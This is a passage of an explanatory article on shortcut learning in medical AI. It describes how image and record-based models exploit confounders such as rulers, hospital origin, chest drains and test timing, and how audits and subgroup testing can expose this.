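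Fifty networks that classify ordinary photographs, again identical except for their random starting points, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than 20-fold, to 2.4 points. A network's score on the standard test was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated one.

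These results show that models with the same held-out score can differ in important behaviour, so a team that retrains a model and gets the same score may still have one that behaves differently. The results do not show that the eye or skin models had learned a particular shortcut.

### Why more of the same data doesn't help

With 1,000 images, the developers in the ruler example know the 50% figure to within about six percentage points. With 100,000 images from the same source, they would know it to within 0.6 points. The larger collection would also include 8,000 malignant lesions without a ruler instead of 80, which could help a network learn what melanoma looks like. But a ruler in the image would still multiply the odds of cancer by four, so the best classifier would still use it.

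A lack of examples wasn't the obstacle in Shah and colleagues' experiments either, since the networks learned the complex features from the same number of examples once the simple one was gone. Large amounts of other data may not be enough. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their test with 30 networks that had first been trained on a far larger set of photographs. These networks were more accurate on both ordinary and distorted pictures, but their scores still varied about 20 times as much on low-contrast pictures as on the standard test. To change what the best classifier does, the developers would need images in which rulers are no more common beside cancers than beside moles, which they could get, for instance, by rebalancing the collection.

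### When networks learn the shortcut, and what else they learn

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that a network trained on coloured digits learns the colour quickly at first, and that the digit itself becomes dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a simplified network also learns the shortcut before the intended feature, provided the shortcut is common and strong enough.

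LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network trained in the ordinary way. Each input is a long list of entries, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither of them predicts it alone. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the answer most of the time. They proved that the network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. If the shortcut disagrees with the answer rarely enough, the network ends up right on almost all the cases where they agree and wrong on almost all the cases where they don't. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn the true rule if the shortcut weren't there.

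When exceptions were more common in their simulations, the network did learn the true rule, but later than the shortcut and in different neurons. It never fully lost the shortcut. In an idealised version with one neuron, the true signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the share of exceptions. With 1% exceptions, it grows less than a quarter as fast as with 10%.

Even if networks learn shortcuts early, starting them on clean data may offer little protection. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using small photographs of ten kinds of object, each overlaid with a texture. The networks first trained on photographs whose texture was unrelated to the object. When tested on pictures whose texture belonged to a different object, they named the right object 30.5% of the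 time and followed the texture 6.8% of the time. After one pass through new training data in which the texture often indicated the object, those figures were 4.7% and 82.7%. After 48 passes, the networks followed the texture every time. The Stanford network had also started out on ordinary photographs, which presumably had no link between rulers and cancer.

That shortcut was extreme, however. In a companion experiment, Park and colleagues kept the networks' features fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. When texture matched the object no more often than chance in training, the classifier identified the object correctly in 56.9% of the conflicting pictures. Its accuracy was still 44.9% when texture matched three times out of four, and fell to 11.4% only when texture always matched.

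Experiments on medical images also suggest that networks often learn the disease along with the shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex predicted the diagnosis 95% of the time. They also trained networks to find drusen, deposits under the retina, in eye scans where an artificial noise pattern predicted the diagnosis equally often.

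| Test images | Chest X-rays: AUC | Eye scans: AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set (eye scans without the noise pattern) | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Shortcut unrelated to the diagnosis | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Link between shortcut and diagnosis reversed | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The network's AUC of 0.46 on the reversed images was close to chance, but it was not relying only on the patient's sex. If it had been, it would have scored about 0.05, because it would have been wrong about almost everyone. The eye-scan network scored 0.99 on scans with no noise pattern, so it had learned to recognise drusen, but it still used the pattern when there was one.

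Müller and Berens also examined the part of the chest X-ray network that fed the diagnosis. From its output, a simple classifier could recover the disease with 68% accuracy and the patient's sex with 85%. A network can carry information about a hospital or a patient without relying on it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out, but the drop on the reversed images is evidence that this network relied on the patient's sex.

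In a version of the experiment with handwritten digits, methods for removing the shortcut helped little until the link was stronger than 85%, which suggests that the ordinary network did not rely much on weaker links. In the invented skin collection, the ruler agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of images. A network trained on it would probably learn much about lesions and also give the ruler some weight, similar to the tendency Novoa described.

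## How do clinical data come to contain misleading signals?

Misleading signals often get into clinical data without anyone making a mistake, as the rulers beside cancers in the Stanford photographs did. Staff pick a machine to suit the patient, start treatment before the last scan, and order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who look unwell. These decisions leave traces in the data, and researchers can add more when they put a dataset together.

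### Hospitals, scanners and departments

A chest X-ray contains a good deal of information about where it was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana images for external validation.

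The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana, partly because the patients differed. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas the Indiana patients were all outpatients. The labeling method also contributed, because the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

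Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the pneumonia images from the two training hospitals, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the picture, had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. The trained networks had these AUCs:

| Trained on | Mount Sinai images | NIH images | Both pooled | Indiana images |
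|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had a high score on the pooled test, 0.931. But on Mount Sinai patients alone, it did no better than the network trained only at Mount Sinai, and on NIH patients alone, it did slightly worse than the one trained only at the NIH. Nearly all of its advantage came from comparing patients across hospitals, typically a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at the NIH, which doctors don't need help doing.

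The pooled-data network's score fell to 0.815 in Indiana, which was still the highest of the three networks there. So pooling the data did not obviously make the network worse, but it made the internal test greatly overstate its performance. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team built five datasets that differed only in those rates. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

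| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the pooled test. As the rates moved further apart, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. The internal rise is clear, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because there were so few cases that each Indiana score could be off by almost 0.1 in either direction.

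Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Part of the explanation is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which varies from site to site. Covering the token would not have been enough to hide the hospital, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

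Data from a single hospital can also contain misleading signals. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without one error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of ward images and 32.8% of emergency department images, so identifying the department would help a network predict pneumonia.

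Several of the same researchers then studied how much a network could depend on such signals in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). Of the 23,602 hip X-rays they collected from Mount Sinai's hospitals, 3% showed a fracture. They also gathered five facts about each patient, such as age and whether they had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. From the X-ray alone, a network could predict all 19 better than chance. It identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

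The researchers then changed the comparison group. For each of the 207 test images showing a fracture, they looked for a fracture-free image from a patient in similar circumstances. If the network had been detecting broken bones, this change should have made little difference to its performance.

| Images without a fracture | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.78 |
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
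| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department and other hospital details | 0.52 |

On the last line, the network did no better than guessing. Matching on age and sex, which researchers might consider a careful check, would not have revealed this.

This network was weak, though. Only 572 of its training images showed a fracture. The team shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, using image features that a network had learned from everyday photographs. This processing may have erased thin cracks in the bone, which would have left the network little to learn from except the patient's circumstances.

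A better network, trained by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed the same kind of test. They used twice as many images, with a fracture rate of 12%. Another network first found the hip joint so that they could crop the picture around it, and they kept the crop at a much higher resolution. When Badgeley's team matched the Adelaide patients, the AUC stayed at 0.99. The team had fewer facts to match on, so the test was less demanding, but it's hard to see how a network could score 0.99 on matched patients without detecting fractures. Not every model trained on data with a misleading signal will depend on that signal.

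Badgeley and colleagues also describe how doctors who use such a model as a second opinion may count the same information twice. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence, even though the score already partly reflects the fall. In a simulation, facts about the patient alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.79. Adding the image score as if it were independent raised this to 0.84, while a model that accounted for the overlap reached 0.86.

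An X-ray contains so much information about a patient's circumstances that a network can appear to predict things the X-ray can't possibly show. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, not far below the 0.78 for hip fractures at Mount Sinai. These results look wrong at once because nobody would expect a knee to show what a person eats or drinks. If the same networks had predicted something plausible, such as future knee pain, researchers might have mistaken an AUC of 0.73 for a discovery.

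### Traces of treatment

Some misleading signals appear in an image because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. For example, doctors may treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. If they take another X-ray afterwards, it shows the tube, and the report still mentions the collapsed lung.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a misleading signal in the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a copy of CheXNet, a chest X-ray model, and saw that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every collapsed lung in the test set and found that 80% had a drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

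Detecting a collapsed lung matters most in patients without a chest drain, because an untreated collapse can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless and already known to the patient's doctors. A hospital that bought the model because of the 0.87 result would be relying on a figure that came mostly from patients who no longer needed the diagnosis. A year earlier, Zech and colleagues had suggested that such a model might miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients because they had no drain.

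A model may perform worse on one group of patients because that group is harder to diagnose, so a gap in performance doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the Adelaide hip network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures are harder to see, which is enough to explain the difference. Collapsed lungs without a drain might likewise include more small or faint cases.

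*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence that the drain itself affects models' predictions. It reports that models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present, whether or not the X-ray was labelled as showing one. The difficulty of finding a small collapse can't explain higher confidence in patients who didn't have one. The drain is the obvious explanation, but some of these patients may have been recovering from a collapse that had left other signs, so the comparison is weaker evidence than testing a model on the same chest with and without a drain.

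Metal implants are another trace of treatment. Oakden-Rayner's team trained a network to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for images with worn joints. The network could use metal as a sign of abnormality because an X-ray with a plate or screw in the bone does count as abnormal. The original labels were unreliable for worn joints, marking them as abnormal only 60% of the time. The team thought the network's weaker performance on worn joints would probably do little harm, because they are seldom an urgent finding. But "abnormal" covered such different things that a good overall score was a poor guide to how well the network detected any one of them.

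### Sick and healthy patients from different collections

Researchers can create a far stronger misleading signal than any hospital does if they take their sick patients from one place and their healthy patients from another. Many did this in 2020, when they wanted to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays but had few images of the disease.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical dataset from that period. The COVID-19 images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, which its curators had gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The images without COVID-19 came from the same NIH collection that contained the chest drains. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, the cropping or the way patients stood, therefore separated the images with COVID-19 from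 those without it perfectly. In the NIH and Mount Sinai data, the hospital had been a strong but imperfect predictor of the diagnosis.

The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance when the team tested them on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers tested two other possible explanations for the drop by changing the models and the labels, but neither change removed it. Large networks might be especially prone to shortcuts, but simpler models did no better. The online collection might also have contained more obvious cases, since people publish X-rays that show an abnormality, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. The gap remained even when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

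The researchers also took one X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it, and swapped the markers that technicians use to show left and right. This cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the sick patient by a factor of about 280 and multiplied the odds for the healthy patient by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the sick patient's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the healthy patient's odds as much. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from a few images, so they show that such details can overturn a prediction, but not how often they do.

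Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on held-out images and badly on images from elsewhere, even though the COVID-19 images and the others came from the same region and one research team had published both. But the images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and those with it from several, and the two sets dated from different periods, when hospitals may have used different equipment or settings.

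External validation could not catch every misleading signal, because some were present in both the American and the Spanish images. In both datasets, networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front, and COVID-19 patients typically had a similar position in the frame. A network could use any of these signals to improve its score at a new hospital, so DeGrave and colleagues concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the performance. That is an estimate, since they didn't measure how much each signal contributed. When they trained another network to turn healthy X-rays into COVID-19 ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, so the images did contain real signs that a network could learn.

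Careful data collection seems to reduce misleading signals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes neural networks that test a dataset for specific shortcuts. In these tests, image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, a dataset could pass both the sharpness and contrast tests and still contain lettering that reveals the diagnosis.

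### What the timing of a blood test reveals

Written records contain the same kind of misleading signal as images. The record of a blood test shows the result, the time, and the fact that somebody decided to order it.

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the 272 kinds of laboratory test they examined, having had the test, whatever the result, was linked to whether the patient was alive three years later. Patients who had the test were less likely to survive for 211 of these tests, and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included tests that doctors typically order at routine check-ups.

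The team then compared how well each test's result and its timing worked as predictors. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. It was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests. The effect was large for the white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection.

| When staff ordered the white cell count | Result | Alive three years later |
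|---|---|---|
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | abnormally high | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal test result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm, because doctors mostly see very sick people at that time of night. Doctors also seldom repeat a test within a day unless something worries them. Early-morning tests come mainly from inpatients, but this explained only part of the pattern.

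Agniel and colleagues object to calling these effects noise or poor data quality, because they carry real information and can improve a prediction. Whether they mislead depends on how the prediction is used, as in the asthma example. A researcher estimating how many patients will die could reasonably include the hour of the test. A doctor who gets a warning based on that hour learns that someone, possibly the same doctor, was worried at 4 am. The signal can also become misleading when hospital routines change. If a ward moved its routine blood tests to 4 am, a model that had learned the old pattern would start to rate ordinary patients as high-risk.

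### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a software company, sells a widely used model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes from the electronic record. The first version used antibiotics as an input. Doctors give antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment.

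Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the model's highest score up to three different cutoffs. The latest was discharge, the next was when the patient met the official criteria for sepsis, and the earliest was the first sign that staff suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

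| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last line matters most to a doctor who wants an early warning, and there the model did no better than chance. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. So even in the middle line, which looks like a fair test of prediction, the model often gets credit for an alert that came after the doctors had acted.

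Copying the doctors can't explain the whole drop, because any model has less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, patient demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it relied on the orders to some extent. The AUC for the whole stay is probably also too high because patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and the others 86, and a longer stay gives a model more chances to produce one high score.

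In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital trains on its own records. The new version's inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four American health systems, and many false alarms.

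Those AUCs are much better than the 0.62 in Michigan, but AUC depends a good deal on how researchers count predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they took the highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. A nurse looking at the screen sees one prediction, not the highest of the stay. Neither figure measures how well the new version performs before anyone suspects sepsis. Measuring that would take a test like the one in Michigan.

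Misleading signals may come partly from the labels that models are trained to predict. Many sepsis models learn to predict when a patient will meet a formal definition called Sepsis-3. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read case histories based on eight real patients and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. If doctors treat real patients as early as they did in the survey, a model could predict the label five hours ahead and still alert them two hours after they had started antibiotics.

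### Tumour features that occur together

A signal can also mislead when it is part of the disease. Cancer doctors often choose a drug according to a tumour's biomarkers, molecular features such as a mutation in a particular gene. Laboratory tests for biomarkers take time and money, so researchers have trained networks to predict them from the stained tissue slides that pathologists examine anyway.

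Biomarkers tend to occur together. In bowel cancer, for example, mutations in the BRAF gene often occur in tumours that also have a fault in DNA repair, which can change how the tissue looks. A network could learn to detect the fault and report a mutation. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 tumours have a mutation, and that a visible feature appears in 160 of those 200 and in 80 of the other 800. A network that detected only the feature would classify 880 tumours correctly and have an AUC of 0.85. But its AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance, both among tumours with the feature and among those without it. It would also miss all 40 patients who had the mutation without the feature, and who might have been helped by a drug aimed at the mutation.

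In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), Dawood, Branson and colleagues analysed data from more than 8,000 patients with four types of cancer. They found strong links between biomarkers, and between biomarkers and features such as a tumour's grade, which describes how abnormal the cells look. When they tested models separately in subgroups of patients, accuracy varied substantially with the status of the linked biomarkers and other tumour features. A model that had learned to detect only the biomarker it was meant to predict should have been less sensitive to the others, though some variation would be normal because some tumours are harder to read.

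They also compared the networks with a much simpler predictor, grade alone. The networks reached just over 80% accuracy, and grade alone reached about 75%. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks added around five percentage points. The subgroup results are stronger evidence of confounding than this comparison. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the networks were only estimating grade, because two methods can score alike and be right about different patients.

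Some tumour biomarkers often occur together, and the pathology models score well because they rely on these links. In The ASCO Post's *Research suggests AI pathology models may take unreliable shortcuts*, Fayyaz Minhas, one of the researchers, compares this to judging a restaurant by the queue outside, which often does indicate good food. Collecting slides from more hospitals may not help much, because the links come largely from the biology of the tumours and would appear in those slides too.

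Minhas also told Pathology in Practice that the study "is not a condemnation of AI in pathology". The team advises keeping the laboratory tests for now, testing models in subgroups and comparing them with simple clinical predictors. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, concludes that ordinary tissue slides contain molecular information that networks can extract. This is compatible with the team's findings, since a slide may contain information about a group of linked biomarkers without showing which of them a particular tumour has.

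### What the clinicians already knew

Apart from the links between biomarkers, most of these signals come from clinicians' judgements. A portable X-ray usually means that someone thought the patient was too ill to move, and a chest drain means that someone had already found the collapsed lung. The rulers and the intensive care for patients with asthma also reflect clinicians' judgements. Clinical data record what clinicians thought and did as well as the disease, and a model trained on them can score well by detecting either.

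A model that has learned to infer clinicians' judgement is least useful before anyone has examined the patient, inserted a drain or ordered a blood culture. Testing it in another hospital may not reveal this, because although the scanners and metal tokens will differ, doctors there will also drain collapsed lungs and order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis. Zech and colleagues warned that models relying on such common habits "may even generalize well" and still be of little use to a doctor.

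## Which checks on data and predictions expose a shortcut?

The Heidelberg team exposed a fault in a commercial network, without examining its inner workings, by showing it the same moles with and without surgical ink. This test requires someone to suspect the ink already. A developer with 25,000 images and no particular suspicion first needs to find possible shortcuts, and can start by checking the data before training a model.

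### Auditing the dataset

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) describe a method for this called G-AUDIT. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the work has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

G-AUDIT examines attributes, meaning facts recorded alongside each image, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and if a network can work it out from the image. The method measures the first as utility and the second as detectability:

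utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

detectability = MI(A; Â) = H(A) − H(A | Â)

Here A is the attribute, Y is the label, and Â is a network's prediction of the attribute from the image alone. MI stands for mutual information, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is the lowest average loss a program can reach using only the overall share of each diagnosis, and H(Y | A) is the lowest it can reach using the attribute as well. In the invented collection of 1,000 skin images, these losses were 0.500 without the ruler and 0.422 with it, so the ruler's utility is 0.078. This figure can't be compared directly with those of Drenkow and colleagues, who also correct for chance and rescale their figures so that 1 means a perfect match.

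Calculating utility takes only a spreadsheet of labels and attributes. To measure detectability, the team trains networks to predict the attribute from the image. They do this in rounds, holding back a different set of images each time, until every image has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

The diagnosis itself can distort this measurement. If an attribute often occurs with melanoma, a network can predict the attribute better than chance just by recognising melanomas, even if the attribute leaves no trace in the image. Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Data AUDIT*, an earlier version of the method. They assigned images a made-up tag linked to the diagnosis, without changing any pixels, and networks predicted the tag well above chance. When they compared only images with the same diagnosis, the apparent detectability disappeared. For images,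 G-AUDIT makes the same correction by training a separate network for each diagnosis.

The 2023 team also added real artefacts to skin images, using 36 combinations of artefact and how strongly it was linked to the diagnosis. Their test correctly classed the artefact as visible in 32 of them. The other four involved very light image compression, which had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones tended to do more damage.

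Drenkow and colleagues then audited the 25,331 training images of ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin lesions, leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

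The height of a picture can help predict cancer because picture size depends on the camera, which depends on the clinic, and some clinics see more cancer than others. The team had shrunk or cropped every image to the same size before the audit, but the networks could still predict the original dimensions, so resizing doesn't remove this kind of signal.

To find out how much harm a utility as small as 0.052 could do, the team stamped an artificial mark on the images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model on each version. They then tested the models on images in which the mark always matched the wrong diagnosis. For a mark about as useful as year or image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. That is an approximate upper limit, because the mark was perfectly visible and no real clinic is likely to reverse the link between camera and cancer completely.

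The zero for skin colour means that skin colour did not help predict malignancy in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would not have improved a model's predictions. A model could still do badly on dark skin if the collection contained few examples of it.

The method's main weakness is that it can test only recorded attributes. Rulers were not among the attributes in the ISIC 2019 audit, so it could not have found the Stanford problem. The 2023 version included them because it used a different collection, HAM10000, for which other researchers had already published ruler and ink labels. Pavlak and colleagues ranked rulers third in order of concern, after image source and skin colour and ahead of ink. The Jerusalem Post's story of two clinics, which ICT&health also tells about G-AUDIT, fits the 2023 audit better because HAM10000 came from two sites.

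The method also examines attributes one at a time, so it could underrate a group of weak signals that are strong when combined. And it can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate clue. Age has a higher utility than sex in the table, but older people get more skin cancer, and a dermatologist would consider age too. Drenkow and colleagues leave this judgement to people who know the disease.

### Hiding the lesion

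Another test, which needs no list of attributes, is to hide the lesion. If a network can still diagnose skin cancer, it must be using something else in the picture.

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, tried this on 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive. They removed information in three steps, training and testing new networks at each one:

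1. They blacked out the inside of the lesion, leaving its outline and the surrounding skin.
2. They covered the lesion with a black rectangle, which hid the shape of its border.
3. They enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in an image of 299 by 299, which was meant to hide the lesion's size as well. This covered about 70% of a typical picture.

Performance fell with each step but stayed well above chance. Even after the third step, the networks' AUC was higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists scored on a set of 100 dermoscopic images. Networks given completely black pictures scored 0.50, the level expected by chance.

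The comparison with dermatologists is the most striking part of the result but also the weakest, because the dermatologists judged different images and the atlas contains many textbook cases chosen for teaching. The comparison with 0.50 is sounder and is enough to show that the edges of these pictures contain information about the diagnosis.

Some of that information may still have come from the lesion. Bissoto and colleagues used a larger rectangle when a lesion was too big for the standard one, so the size of the black area could identify the largest lesions, and melanomas tend to be larger than moles. The remaining skin might also contain medical clues, such as sun damage. The team thought the edges were unlikely to hold useful clues, because none of the checklists dermatologists use to diagnose melanoma would apply to what was left.

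A second experiment supports their suspicion that the data were at fault. They gave networks maps of the structures dermatologists look for inside a lesion, such as streaks and globules. These networks did worse than networks that saw only the skin around the lesion. But the maps were less detailed than a dermatologist's own observations, so they may have left out much of what matters for diagnosis.

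A more basic limit of the test is that the networks had trained on pictures with the lesion hidden, so they had to use the background. A network that can see the lesion might mostly ignore the background, so the result shows that a shortcut is available but not that an ordinary network uses it. The comparison of molecular predictors with tumour grade alone has the same limit. Finding out what a particular network uses requires paired images or some way of looking inside it, such as saliency maps. Hiding the lesion also doesn't identify the signal in the background. When Bissoto's group later labelled rulers, ink and other visible objects by hand, none of them accounted for much.

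### Testing subgroups separately

In subgroup testing, the tester divides the test images by some attribute, such as whether they show a ruler, and scores a finished model on each group separately. In the invented collection, the model that used both lesion and ruler would have a specificity of 0% on images with a ruler and 80% on images without one.

That difference exposes the shortcut. Comparing only the AUCs of the two groups could miss it, because both are 0.80. Both are lower than the overall 0.87, which is the warning sign. Inside each group, every image has a ruler or none does, so the ruler can't help with the ranking. Similarly, the pneumonia network that Zech's team trained on two hospitals scored much higher on the pooled images than within either hospital.

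The usual difficulty is that some groups are small. In a held-out test of 300 of these images, about 24 would be malignant lesions without a ruler. If the model detected 19 of them, its sensitivity would be 79%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 91%. The developers couldn't tell whether the model misses one in ten of these cancers or four in ten. The sharp drop in specificity would be obvious even in a test this small, but real shortcuts seldom have such extreme effects.

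Dividing the data more finely makes each group smaller and raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester compares 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look different by luck.

Subgroups can also differ in more than the attribute that defines them. In an example from *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* (2022), if most of the older patients' slides came from one scanner, a tester might blame age for a fault that the scanner caused. The paper recommends checking that scanners are spread evenly across age groups, while allowing for diagnoses that differ with age.

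As with an audit, somebody has to record the attribute first. The low score for collapsed lungs without a chest drain was discovered only because a radiologist noted which images showed drains.

### Shortcut testing

A model may do worse on a subgroup only because the subgroup's cases are harder, as with the subtle hip fractures. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to distinguish this from a shortcut. The researchers vary how much age information a model's internal features contain and check whether the unequal errors vary with it.

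They started with a network that detects fluid around the lungs in the NIH's chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, they could strengthen this output's influence, which added information about age to the features, or reverse it, which removed that information. They trained 125 models, using 25 settings with five random starting points each.

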